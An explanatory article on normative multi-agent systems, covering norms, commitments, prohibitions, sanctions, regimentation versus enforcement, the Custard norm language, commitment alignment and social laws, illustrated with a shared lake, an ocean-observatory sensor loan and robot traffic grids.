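# Norms, Commitments, Prohibitions and Sanctions in Multi-Agent Systems

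## Autonomous agents, norms and expectations

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment, so that what one does affects what the others can achieve. An agent is any program, person or organisation that chooses its own actions. The bidding programs in an online auction form a multi-agent system, as do delivery robots from several firms and the pedestrians who share a pavement with them. A norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of such a group expect of one another and whose violation matters to them. Computer scientists became interested in norms because they wanted to know how the whole system can work efficiently while each agent keeps control of its own decisions, a question that *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) takes from sociology.

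A firm that owns all the agents in a system can program them to cooperate, but nobody can do this for agents with different owners. Singh (2012), in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, illustrates this with the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project through which laboratories, universities, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and sensors. The project owns few of these instruments. Each participant's software serves that participant, whose interests at best partly match those of the others, and an owner can replace its program without asking anyone. Singh concludes that no one can prescribe how each participant decides. The system can only set rules for how participants deal with one another, e.g. that a researcher puts an instrument into power-save mode at the end of an experiment. Administrators have usually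 settled such matters by ad hoc negotiation, but Singh does not expect this to work with thousands of participants and tens of thousands of instruments.

### Five agents on one lake

Suppose five agents, A to E, fish the same lake. Each is a program that runs a boat for a different owner and decides when to send the boat out, how much fish to take and what to tell the other agents. The lake is a shared resource, meaning a stock or facility that many agents use and that one agent's use can diminish for the others.

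Suppose that a trip in the breeding season brings an agent fish worth 3, but the loss of young fish later reduces the value of each of the five agents' catches by 1. Agent A then gains 2 by going out, whatever the others do. But if all five go out, each gains 3 and loses 5, leaving it 2 worse off than if all had stayed in harbour. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by taking an action, but all are worse off if all take it. Better software does not help, because an agent that calculates its owner's gain more accurately is more certain to go out.

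The agents therefore make a commitment that each will report every catch to the other four. A commitment is a norm in which one agent (the subject) owes it to another (the object) to ensure that something happens (the consequent) if a condition holds (the antecedent). When A is the subject, the other four are the object. The antecedent is that A has landed a catch. The consequent is that A reports it, and this determines whether A has satisfied or violated the norm.

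They also agree to prohibit fishing in the breeding season. The antecedent of this norm is that it is the breeding season, and the consequent is that A fishes. A violates the norm by bringing about the consequent. An agent that violates either norm faces a sanction, which is a smaller quota (the amount of fish it may take) next season.

Sanctions can be positive. For example, the group could reward a reliable reporter with a larger quota. Sanctions also need not be material. *Noe* (2021), a paper on simulated agents with emotions, applies the same four-part description of norms from Singh to a queue in a grocery shop. If Bob jumps the queue, Alice may scold him or only look disgusted, and both count as sanctions.

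### Regularities, expectations and norms

All five boats leave harbour at dawn because the fish bite then. This is a regularity, a pattern in what agents do. B has noticed it and plans to use the jetty at eight, when the other boats are away, so B has an expectation in the sense of a prediction. If A leaves at noon one day, B finds the jetty occupied and corrects its prediction, but has no ground for complaint. Reporting catches, by contrast, is a norm, because if A fails to report one, B can hold it against A even if B predicted the failure.

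The word "expect" can refer to a belief about what others will do or a belief about what they think one ought to do, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in calling the first an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. On Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they have both expectations. Singh (2025), in the university course *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, emphasizes the normative kind and teaches that a norm is a legitimate expectation, stronger than a mere convention.

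How agents act, how others predict they will act and how others require them to act can all differ. For example, the norm on the lake may require agents to report every catch, while they report nine in ten and each predicts that the others report only five in ten. An observer who mistook the regularity for the norm would conclude that agents may leave one catch in ten unreported. An agent that acts on its prediction may stop reporting because it sees no point in being honest alone, and if the others reason the same way, the prediction comes true.

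People make this kind of mistake about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study by Dawes in which every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of their fellow landlords would. Such statements are weaker evidence than what landlords actually did. The same entry describes a norm that persisted although hardly anyone could be seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey. A count of shared meals would have missed the norm of sharing, even though that norm explains why they hunted alone.

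Agents follow some standards simply because they predict that others will. If boats keep to the right in a narrow channel, A gains nothing by keeping left. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such conventions as solutions to coordination games, in which each party does best by doing what the others do. By contrast, predicting that the other four will stay in harbour during the breeding-season closure does not change what A would gain from a trip, so correct predictions alone cannot sustain the closure.

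### A locked gate or a fine

Regimentation means designing a system so that a violation is impossible. For the harbour closure, this could be a gate across the mouth that stays locked for the whole breeding season. Under enforcement, the violation remains possible and the group responds to it afterwards, for example by leaving the harbour open and fining any boat that goes out. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the contrast with public transport, where one operator puts barriers in front of the platform and another lets everyone board and sends an inspector through the train. It adds that passengers can break a barrier, so most real regimentation makes violations rare rather than impossible.

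The gate makes compliance nearly certain without anyone having to patrol the lake, but it takes the decision away from the agents, even in cases that its designer did not foresee. If a boat from the far shore capsizes in the breeding season, no agent can go out to help. A fine leaves agents free to help, but also free to break the norm and fish, which an agent will do if the catch is worth more to it than the fine or if it expects to escape notice. The group therefore needs monitoring, which means that someone has to observe behaviour to decide whether an agent satisfied or violated the norm. The fine also limits autonomy because, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) points out, an agent that pays keeps its freedom to decide but has fewer resources to act with.

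In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre report the common view that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. They remark that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally, so the size of these drawbacks is not well settled. They also describe a method between preventing violations and punishing them. The system lets the act happen, checks a condition afterwards and reverses the act if the condition fails, so the method works only for acts that can be undone. Their example is a rule against throwing a six. Regimenting it in advance would require forbidding all throws of the die, whereas a later check can cancel only the sixes. Similarly, a warden on the lake could inspect the boats at the jetty and return any live breeding fish to the water.

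Many norms cannot be regimented. A gate can block an action but cannot make an agent perform one. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a norm that readers return library books within two weeks, and the commitment to report each catch is of the same type. The harbour could stay closed to a boat that has filed no report, but the agent could then file a false one. The ocean project also cannot stop a researcher from changing the firmware of a borrowed instrument, because the researcher physically has it. Singh instead provides for complaints and for sanctions such as having to replace the instrument.

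Regimentation may be unwise even where it is feasible. Singh describes a researcher who has agreed not to publish joint results alone, but who discovers a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of a bay and tells the press. The sanctioning process clears the researcher, who acted to protect public health. A system that blocked the message would have kept the danger secret. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar case with a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. They warn that operators of digital environments will be tempted to replace norms with constraints, because this is much easier there than on a street, and that doing so may infringe people's rights. They also argue that institutions can learn from deliberate violations, since a norm may be at fault if many agents disobey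 it and give reasons. Their argument rests on examples and conceptual analysis rather than an experiment, so it does not show how often violations would do more good than harm.

Singh holds that a norm must be violable, and Andrighetto and colleagues say that the concept makes little sense where no violation is conceivable. On this view, a perfect gate would make the closure something like a physical fact about the lake rather than a norm.

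### Imposed and emergent norms

Andrighetto and colleagues describe two ways a norm can come about. An authority that represents the group can create it, or it can arise from the members' mutual beliefs about how to handle a situation. A fisheries office, for example, could write the closure into the rules before the first boat sails. The closure could also develop among the agents if C stays in harbour for the breeding season after a poor year, D copies it, and in time the others complain about any boat that goes out.

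Researchers say a norm has emerged when one behaviour has spread to a set share of a population, often 90%. This test is convenient for simulations, but because it counts only behaviour, it cannot distinguish a norm from a regularity such as leaving harbour at dawn. For systems with explicit norms, *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) suggests measuring the share of agents that have recognised the norm and decided to adopt it. This measure is closer to the concept of a norm, but an observer would need some access to the agents' decisions.

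The agents in such simulations often start without any norms and use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number as a reward for each, and gradually comes to favour those that have led to higher totals. On the lake, the reward could be the weight of fish landed. An agent that fishes in the breeding season gets a large reward immediately. If a smaller quota regularly follows, its total over two seasons may fall, and the agent learns to stay in harbour during the breeding season. It can learn this without representing the closure as a rule or the smaller quota as a response to its fishing.

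Every agent can know an imposed norm from the first day, but its author has to foresee the circumstances and reach the agents. Boella and colleagues summarise a study by Davidsson and Johansson, which concluded that the more open an artificial society is, the more it depends on the owners and designers of individual agents for norm-governed behaviour. Emergent norms need no author, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many social norms persist despite being harmful, inefficient or widely disliked, and that nobody can amend them as a parliament amends a law. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) extends this concern to AI agents, among which non-conformity could be punished through informal monitoring, gossip and reputation without anyone having decided that it should be.

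A system can combine the two routes. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* describes a scheme in which some agents propose new norms or revisions and must agree on them collectively. A separate component then gives final approval and adds the norm to the system.

### Origins of the field

Modern deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, began with a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Computer scientists adopted it because it can describe behaviour that is forbidden but happens anyway. In 1993 Meyer and Wieringa complained that specifications of computer systems usually just ruled out illegal behaviour, which left open what should happen when it occurred. Sociologists contributed a fuller account of norms. In a 1965 article quoted by Boella and colleagues, Jack Gibbs wrote that norms involve a shared evaluation of what behaviour ought to be, a shared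 expectation of what it will be, and reactions such as sanctions.

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen brought these traditions together at a symposium in Hatfield, England, in April 2005, under the name NorMAS, for normative multi-agent systems. The resulting definition of such a system requires that agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and that the system specifies how far they may change them. At a second meeting in 2007, at the Dagstuhl seminar centre in Germany, participants shifted the emphasis to the mechanisms by which agents communicate norms, detect violations and enforce compliance. Grossi and colleagues report that they did so because newcomers to an open system may not know the norms, and because a group cannot leave the central infrastructure to enforce norms that emerge among the agents. Further Dagstuhl seminars followed in 2009 and 2012. In the volume from the 2012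 seminar, Andrighetto and colleagues still offer several definitions of a norm and call complete agreement on one impossible.

*Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to apply this work to agents built on large language models. For example, *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes that human programmers and AI agents on the same team coordinate through explicit commitments that both people and machines can read. The first norms would come from project policies and ethical guidelines.

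## How commitments are written down and tracked

People and programs can both rely on a commitment only if both can read it, so it needs a fixed form. Singh proposes one with five parts:

`Norm(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent)`

Four of these parts also described the norms on the lake. The context is the organisation in which the norm arises. The organisation sets rules for its members, hears their complaints about one another and can expel them. If a norm applies unconditionally, its antecedent is "true".

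Singh's scenarios for the Ocean Observatories Initiative include two laboratories, Chesapeake and Monterey, which share instruments through a joint organisation for research on salinity and algae. Suppose that Chesapeake lends Monterey a salinity sensor from 1 March to 31 August but may need it back early. In Singh's own example, a borrower has to return an instrument within one hour of a request. Laboratories on opposite coasts need longer, so Monterey gets seven days. The commitment on early recall then has these parts:

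- Subject: Monterey
- Object: Chesapeake
- Context: the Salinity and Algae organisation
- Antecedent: Chesapeake recalls the sensor by 31 August
- Consequent: Monterey returns the sensor within seven days of the recall

The laboratories would write a separate commitment for the return at the end of the loan.

### Five types of norm

Singh uses the same five parts for five types of norm. In each type, one of the two agents is liable, meaning it may have to make an effort, give up some freedom or suffer a penalty. The other is privileged, meaning it gains a claim or an option.

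| Type | Meaning | Example | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject owes it to the object that the consequent will come about if the antecedent holds | Monterey will return the sensor within seven days of a recall | Liable | Privileged |
| Authorization | The object permits the subject to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds | Monterey may use the sensor between 7 and 9 p.m. | Privileged | Liable |
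| Power | The object enables the subject to bring about the consequent by declaring it | Chesapeake can add the sensor to the organisation's directory by saying so | Privileged | Liable |
| Prohibition | The object forbids the subject to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds | Monterey must not change the sensor's firmware | Liable | Privileged |
| Sanction | The object will penalise the subject if the antecedent holds | Chesapeake will give Monterey a poor rating if it changes the firmware | Liable | Privileged |

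Singh thus treats a threatened penalty as a norm of its own, and his fifth type leaves out rewards.

An agent can have the power to do something without being authorized to do it, though the two are easy to confuse. Singh describes a system administrator who can admit people to the ocean project by creating accounts for them, but who must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account without approval, the new member is still admitted, but she has violated a prohibition, so the project may revoke the account and penalise her. A power can even be a burden. If Yong can publish a report just by sending an email and Zhang cannot, only Yong risks publishing something prohibited.

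The definition of authorization is less settled than the table suggests. In Singh's model, Monterey violates the authorization if it uses the sensor at 10 p.m., even though Monterey is the privileged party. *Custard*, a 2016 paper by Chopra and Singh on computing the state of norms, starts from what the authorised agent may expect, so Chesapeake would violate the authorization by blocking Monterey at 8 p.m. The paper assumes, however, that access controls always admit an authorised agent, so this violation cannot occur. Two organisations that exchange authorizations would have to agree on one of these definitions, because the choice determines which party is at fault.

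Agents usually acquire several norms at once by taking on a role. In one of Singh's examples, a teacher who joins a summer camp as an educator may read all the camp's datasets and can admit pupils, but has to answer their requests for help. To use a scientist's instrument, which the role does not cover, he has to negotiate further terms with its owner, such as a promise not to reboot it.

### Why the norm has an object

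In standard deontic logic, O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". Prohibition and permission can be defined from O, since p is forbidden if O(not-p) holds and permitted otherwise. If p stands for "the sensor is back at Chesapeake by 17 June", then O(p) doesn't specify who must return the sensor or who is entitled to its return. Singh (2025) calls this a zero-agent concept in the lecture slides *Norms and Organizations*. "You are obliged to return the sensor" is a one-agent concept, because it identifies the borrower but not the lender.

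Specifying the norm's object makes clear who may complain and who may waive the norm. If the sensor is late, Chesapeake can complain. It can also waive the norm by telling Monterey to keep the sensor. A school class waiting for the sensor's readings can do neither, even if it suffers most from the delay. The object therefore need not be the agent that benefits. *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh's essay on common confusions about the concept, gives the example of a shipper that commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer. The customer benefits, but the merchant is the object. In another example, a constable commits to a district attorney to arrest a citizen, who hardly benefits.

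The context determines where a complaint goes. Singh describes Ryzard, a researcher at Monterey, who misuses an instrument belonging to Bejan at Chesapeake. Bejan has no authority over Ryzard, so he complains to the Chesapeake organisation. Chesapeake passes the complaint through the Salinity and Algae organisation to Monterey, which can then penalise Ryzard or risk expulsion from the joint organisation. This process works only because each norm identifies its parties and the organisation that backs them.

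Some duties, such as closing data streams that nobody needs, seem to be owed to no one in particular. Artikis and Pitt's *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, a survey of ways to specify systems whose members come from different developers, describes how Singh handled these duties in an earlier version of his model. He considered the "ought" of classical deontic logic unsuitable because what an agent ought to do always depends on a context, so he rewrote it as a commitment to the group as a whole. A laboratory then owes it to the ocean project to close its unneeded streams, and the project can complain or grant an exemption.

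Logicians have also studied directed obligations, which one agent owes to another, so the contrast with deontic logic applies only to its impersonal forms. Singh accepts in his essay that an active commitment corresponds to a directed obligation, but in his view the two still differ in the commitment's organisational context, its lack of moral overtones, the operations agents can perform on it, and its origin. A designer can impose an obligation, whereas a commitment must originate in something the committed agent communicated. If Chesapeake announces that Monterey has promised to repair the sensor, but Monterey never said so, no commitment exists.

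### From creation to satisfaction or violation

Monterey signs the loan agreement on 1 March, which creates the commitment. Nothing is due yet, because Chesapeake has not asked for the sensor back. On 10 June, Chesapeake recalls the sensor after an oil spill leads to a rush of requests for data. The antecedent now holds, so the commitment becomes detached, and Monterey unconditionally owes the return of the sensor by 17 June.

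Depending on what the laboratories do, the commitment could end in any of these ways:

| Event | Date | State |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor arrives at Chesapeake | 15 June | Satisfied |
| The sensor has not arrived by the end of 17 June | 18 June | Violated |
| Chesapeake has not recalled the sensor by the end of 31 August | 1 September | Expired |
| Monterey withdraws from the commitment | 20 May | Cancelled |
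| Chesapeake tells Monterey to keep the sensor | 12 June | Released |

A commitment can be satisfied before its antecedent occurs. If Monterey finishes its study early and sends the sensor back on 1 May, the commitment is satisfied under Singh's model, even though Chesapeake never asked for the sensor. A commitment can also be fulfilled in parts. If Monterey owes both the sensor and its calibration log, and the sensor arrives on 15 June, only a commitment to deliver the log remains.

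The commitment ends early if the subject cancels it or the object releases the subject from it. A release does not count against Monterey, since the only agent entitled to the return has given up its claim. Whether cancelling violates the commitment depends on when it happens. In Singh's model, a commitment is violated only if its antecedent is true and its consequent false when it ends. Monterey therefore violates the commitment by cancelling on 11 June, the day after the recall, but not by cancelling on 20 May.

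This is a weakness for Chesapeake, because Monterey could withdraw as soon as it hears of the oil spill. According to Singh's slides, cancelling may lead to sanctions, but someone has to write the norm that provides for them. The slides reproduce a contract with such a norm, in which a university juggling club agrees to perform at a dinner for £160 and keeps £90 if the client cancels with at least 24 hours' notice.

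Two further operations, delegation and assignment, change the parties to a commitment. Delegation replaces the subject. For example, Monterey could delegate the return to an institute whose staff are about to travel east. Monterey may remain responsible, in which case, in Singh's model, its commitment is suspended and can resume if the institute fails. Assignment replaces the object. If Chesapeake has promised the sensor to a third laboratory, it can assign its claim to that laboratory, which may then complain about a late return or release Monterey from the commitment.

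The state of one commitment can also be the antecedent of another. Let c1 be Monterey's commitment to return the sensor. The Salinity and Algae organisation (SA) could then make this commitment to Chesapeake in the context of the ocean project (OOI):

`c2 = Commitment(SA, Chesapeake, OOI, violated(c1), compensation)`

If Monterey misses the deadline, c1 is violated, which detaches c2. Chesapeake then has a claim against the organisation even if Monterey never pays. Singh does not allow norms that refer to themselves or to one another in a circle.

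### Intentions, predictions and message sequences

In everyday speech, and in much early work on AI, an agent is committed to a plan if it is determined to carry it out. Singh's essay distinguishes this from a commitment to another agent, using the example of an airline that books 120 passengers on a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to each of the 120, but it cannot intend to seat them all. It predicts that at least 20 will not turn up, in which case it keeps all the commitments that fall due. Otherwise, it compensates the passengers it leaves behind and still gains on average. The airline need not be deceiving anyone, because it may sincerely believe that everyone who turns up will get a seat.

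Some earlier researchers tried to define commitments in terms of mutual belief, in which each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that a commitment does not depend on what either party believes. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to keep her from accepting another offer, and Alessia suspects this. Neither believes that Bianca will supply the camera, but Alessia can still accept the offer and complain when no camera arrives. If the commitment consisted of a shared belief, she would have no grounds for complaint. Agents also generally cannot establish mutual belief by exchanging messages when those messages can take any length of time to arrive.

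An agent can also commit itself to a claim. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) distinguishes practical commitments, which oblige an agent to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, in which an agent takes a position on a supposed fact. Monterey makes a practical commitment when it promises to return the sensor and a dialectical one when it reports that the sensor works. The same message can create either kind, depending on convention. Singh's essay compares a stockbroker's price quote, which only informs a trader of the last known price, with a merchant's quote, which a customer can treat as an offer. Convention also determines how long an offer stands, so a quote to a business customer may be good for 30 days and an air fare for a minute.

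Singh's test for compliance ignores the order of messages. An agent complies if no exchange ends with a commitment that it owes outright and has not satisfied. Engineers, by contrast, have traditionally described business dealings as fixed sequences of messages, which for the sensor might be a recall, an acknowledgement, a shipping notice and a receipt. If Monterey skips the acknowledgement but has the sensor back in two days, it has kept its commitment despite breaking the sequence. If it sends the acknowledgement and the shipping notice on time but packs the wrong instrument, it has not done what it owes, even though it has followed the sequence so far.

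Commitments also let agents choose how to fulfill them. For example, Singh describes a merchant who has promised a customer a cello string of a particular make. The merchant may take the oldest one in stock or the one nearest the ladder. If the commitment required the oldest string, the customer could hardly check it, and any merchant who wanted to join the market would have to track the age of its stock.

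This flexibility requires more computation. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), a collection of position statements by nine researchers, Frank Dignum argues that designers should ask whether an application needs this flexibility. A fixed message sequence requires very little shared understanding of what the messages mean. He considers the extra complexity justified in open systems whose environment keeps changing. Designers can also translate a set of commitments into a fixed state diagram that simple programs can follow. Singh points out that such a diagram often covers more cases than one drawn by hand but loses the flexibility of explicit commitments.

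### Computing the state from stored events

Custard is a language that Chopra and Singh designed so that a program can work out the state of each norm from events in a database. Suppose the database has one table for loans, one for recalls and one for returns, and every entry has a loan number and a date. The commitment on early recall would look like this:

```
commitment EarlyRecall borrower to lender
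create     Loaned
detach     Recalled [Loaned, Loaned + 184]
discharge  Returned [0, Recalled + 8]
```

The brackets give the period, in days, in which an event must happen. The event must come before the upper limit, so "Loaned + 184" allows recalls up to and including 31 August, and "Recalled + 8" allows returns up to and including 17 June. "Discharge" is Custard's word for satisfying a commitment. The four lines apply to every loan in the database because Custard matches events by loan number.

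Custard defines each state by the events that have or have not happened:

| State | Condition | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The loan has happened | 1 March |
| Detached | The loan and a timely recall have happened | 10 June |
| Satisfied | A timely return has happened, together with the loan or a timely recall | 15 June |
| Violated | The loan and a timely recall have happened, but no timely return | 18 June |
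| Expired | The loan has happened, but no timely recall | 1 September |

If a state requires two events, it begins on the date of the later one. If it requires that an event did not happen, it begins when the deadline for that event has passed. On 14 June, for example, Chesapeake has recalled the sensor and Monterey has not yet returned it. A query that checked only for a recall without a return would report a violation, then withdraw it when the sensor arrived the next day. Custard reports nothing until the deadline has passed. Chopra and Singh prove that every expression in the language is stable, meaning that once Custard has determined that a norm is violated, later events cannot change the result.

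Whoever writes a listing still has to think through unusual cases. Suppose Monterey returns the sensor unasked on 1 May. Under Singh's general model, this satisfies the commitment. But the deadline in the listing runs from a recall, so without one the query finds no timely return and on 1 September would show the commitment as expired. This does no harm here, but a borrower that wanted credit for returning instruments early would not get it.

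Chopra and Singh developed Custard with an example from health care, in which a patient keeps medical records with an online storage provider and lets others, such as a health coach, read them. Their listings include norms that count events. In one, the provider commits to declare a reader "out of compliance" if, more than twice in a year, the reader violates the prohibition on forwarding records.

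A compiler turns each listing into much longer queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. In Singh's slides, a commitment of a few lines for a discounted sale becomes five queries totaling 1,060 lines, 413 of which serve only to find violations. Chopra and Singh conclude that writing such queries by hand would be slow and error-prone. This is plausible, but they support it with the length of the queries rather than a trial with programmers.

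A query can be no more accurate than the events in the database. If the sensor arrives on 15 June and nobody records it, Custard will report a violation on 18 June. Chopra and Singh leave to future work how to handle uncertain events and how to keep several databases synchronized.

### When messages cross

In a system without a central authority, each agent works out the state of its commitments from the messages it has sent and received. Suppose that on 10 June Chesapeake sends its recall just as Monterey sends a message cancelling the commitment. Chesapeake's records show the recall first, so Monterey already owed the return outright and the cancellation came too late. Monterey's records show the cancellation first, so the commitment no longer existed when the recall arrived. On 18 June Chesapeake finds a violation and Monterey finds that it owed nothing, although both have calculated correctly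 from their own records.

*Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) studies how to prevent such disagreements. It defines two agents as aligned if, whenever the object infers that a commitment holds, the subject infers it too. The converse is not required, because an agent that believes it owes more than others expect does not let them down.

In their main example, a seller called Bookie offers Alice a book for $12. Alice rejects the offer, but before her rejection arrives, Bookie repeats it. Bookie receives the rejection last and concludes that there is no offer, while Alice receives the repeated offer last and concludes that she can still buy the book.

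Chopra and Singh reject the obvious remedy of making each agent wait for an acknowledgement before a change takes effect, because an agent would then need the other's approval to cancel a commitment, or even to satisfy one. They also object to numbering the commitments, another possible remedy, because it complicates reasoning. If Bookie has promised one book for a payment of $12 and a second book for the same payment, Alice should be able to infer that $12 buys both. With numbered commitments, the agents would have to keep track of which ones each inference came from.

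Their own solution changes what the messages do:

- Repeating an offer that has already been in force has no effect. When Bookie's second message arrives, Alice therefore ignores it, and both conclude that there is no offer. To make the same offer again, Bookie attaches a new reference to the payment and the book.
- A rejection also counts against an offer that has not arrived yet. If Alice's rejection overtakes the offer on another route, the offer has no effect when it comes.
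- Each agent passes on news that the other needs. The object reports that the antecedent has come about, and the subject reports that it has brought about the consequent. If Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake when the sky is clear, and she is in a basement, Bob has to tell her about the sky.
- The parties agree in advance whether a cancellation or an antecedent takes priority if the two cross.

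In the sensor example, the last rule determines the outcome. If the recall takes priority, Monterey has to renew its commitment when the recall arrives. If the cancellation takes priority, Chesapeake has to release Monterey. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either, but the choice determines who bears the risk, so a lender would want recalls to take priority and a borrower would want cancellations to.

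Chopra and Singh prove that agents that follow these rules will agree, however long messages are delayed. The proof assumes that the agents interpret messages the same way and send the notices that the rules require. It covers only the points at which neither agent has a notice left to send. An agent that gains from a disagreement could withhold a notice, so the rules protect against network delays but not against dishonest agents.

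### Commitments without motives

Chesapeake can learn from a public commitment what Monterey owes, but not whether Monterey wants to return the sensor or is trying to. Dignum raises this objection in the collection by Chopra and colleagues. He argues that everyone can determine which commitments a message creates, but that this does not show how the agents will behave, because no one has properly defined the relation between commitments and behaviour. He thinks replacing beliefs and intentions with commitments only moves the problem elsewhere.

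The reply is that someone who cannot see inside the agents should be able to check a commitment. FIPA, a standards body for software agents, had defined the meaning of messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents exchanging them. Under such a definition, Chesapeake could prove that Monterey had misused the message "the sensor works" only by showing that Monterey did not believe it. Chesapeake has no access to Monterey's program, which may contain nothing that clearly counts as a belief. To check the commitment, Chesapeake needs only the dates of the recall and the return. The nine researchers broadly agree that in open systems the meaning of messages should rest on social relations rather than mental states. Dignum himself points out that outsiders often cannot inspect an agent's beliefs and intentions. He suggests that an institution could regulate behaviour according to the agents'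 commitments, provided the agents know of it and accept it.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis make a different criticism in the same collection. They accept that meanings must be public but doubt that commitments alone can describe a negotiation or a vote, which may also require notions such as institutional power. Singh's five types partly answer this criticism, since power is one of them.

The reply to Dignum is convincing on whether Monterey kept its word. It is less helpful to Chesapeake on 1 March, when it has to decide whether to lend the sensor. Singh concedes that a commitment is more likely to be effective if the subject shares the goal and is competent to achieve it, but Chesapeake cannot learn either from the commitment. If Monterey has borrowed before, Chesapeake can look up how many past commitments Monterey satisfied and how many it violated. A new borrower has no such record,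 so Chesapeake has to rely on what it can observe during the loan and on what the borrower stands to lose by a violation.

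## Prohibitions and how violations are detected

The agents on the lake prohibit fishing in the breeding season, say from 1 April to 20 May. If A fishes on 10 April, it violates the ban, and nothing it does later can undo that. If A stays in harbour on 10 April, the others can't yet conclude that it has satisfied the ban, because it could still fish on any of the next 40 days. They have to wait until 21 May.

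A commitment works the other way round. Suppose A has also promised to hand in its logbook by 20 May. It satisfies the commitment as soon as it hands in the logbook, but the others can establish a violation only after the deadline. Removing the end date changes what they can establish about each norm:

| Norm | When it is satisfied | When it is violated |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fishing from 1 April to 20 May | On 21 May, if A has not fished | As soon as A fishes |
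| Ban on fishing with no end date | Never | As soon as A fishes |
| Commitment to hand in the logbook by 20 May | As soon as A hands it in | On 21 May, if A has not handed it in |
| Commitment to hand in the logbook, with no deadline | As soon as A hands it in | Never |

A can never finish complying with a ban that has no end date, because it could still break the ban in the future. If a commitment has no deadline, A can always say that it will hand in the logbook later.

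Singh judges a prohibition, like a commitment, by whether its antecedent and consequent are true when it ends. The agent has violated the prohibition if both are true, and satisfied it if only the antecedent is true. If only the consequent is true, as when an agent fishes in March, when the prohibition's condition doesn't hold, the agent has neither violated nor satisfied it.

This test requires careful wording. If the consequent were "A is fishing", A could fish all April and pass the test by being in harbour when the ban ended. The consequent has to be "A has fished during the ban", which stays true once it becomes true. Custard, the language for computing the state of norms, avoids the problem because its prohibitions name the violating event:

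```
prohibition ClosedSeason boat by group
create     SeasonClosed
violate    Fished [SeasonClosed, SeasonClosed + 50]
```

Without the brackets, this ban would have no end date. Singh's own example forbids anyone who receives a patient's data from forwarding it. It has no brackets, so a query can find violations but can never find that a recipient has satisfied the prohibition.

The asymmetry depends on whether a norm requires something once or throughout a period, so some commitments behave like prohibitions. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) call these achievement and maintenance obligations in *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, which analyses the lease for a berth in a marina. The tenant has an achievement obligation to pay within ten weekdays of receiving the invoice. The marina has a maintenance obligation to keep the berth free for the tenant from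 1 April to 1 November. The marina violates this obligation if another yacht occupies the berth for a day, but it can show that it has complied only after the season ends.

Some obligations continue after a missed deadline and others do not. A tenant who pays late still owes the rent, but there is no point in delivering a wedding cake after the wedding. A ban may likewise end or continue after it is violated. If the ban on the lake ended for A with its first violation, A could fish for the remaining 40 days at no further risk. The group would therefore want the ban to continue and each trip to count as a separate violation.

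### Laws chosen in advance

Some prohibitions exist mainly to keep agents out of one another's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied how a designer could choose them before the agents start to act. One of their examples was a Stanford project to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, which different members of the department would program. No single programmer could plan for all the encounters between them, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. But if every robot kept to the right, they could avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

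A social law in their sense is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which agents must not take it. The designer lists the situations that an agent may need to reach. The law is useful if an agent in any of these situations has a permitted plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other, as long as the other agents obey the law. The law must therefore forbid enough to keep agents from blocking one another but still leave each agent a permitted route.

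Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on robots that move between the cells of a square grid and must never occupy the same cell. Their first traffic law requires all robots to keep moving along a single closed route that passes through every cell. The robots need no sensors and never collide, because they all advance at the same speed. But on a 100 by 100 grid the route has 10,000 cells, so a robot must take 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

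Their second law assumes that a robot can detect others in neighbouring cells. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with rows alternating between right and left and columns between down and up. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the column has priority. A robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it follows a prescribed pattern of moves and waits.

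This law also rules out collisions, but it leaves each robot free to choose the order of its destinations and much of its route. On a grid with *n* cells along each side, a robot can complete a trip in roughly *t* + 2*n* steps, where *t* is the number of steps the trip would take on an empty grid. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long. On long trips the robot uses hardly any extra energy, because it can switch off while it waits. These results hold for large grids where the number of robots is small compared with *n*.

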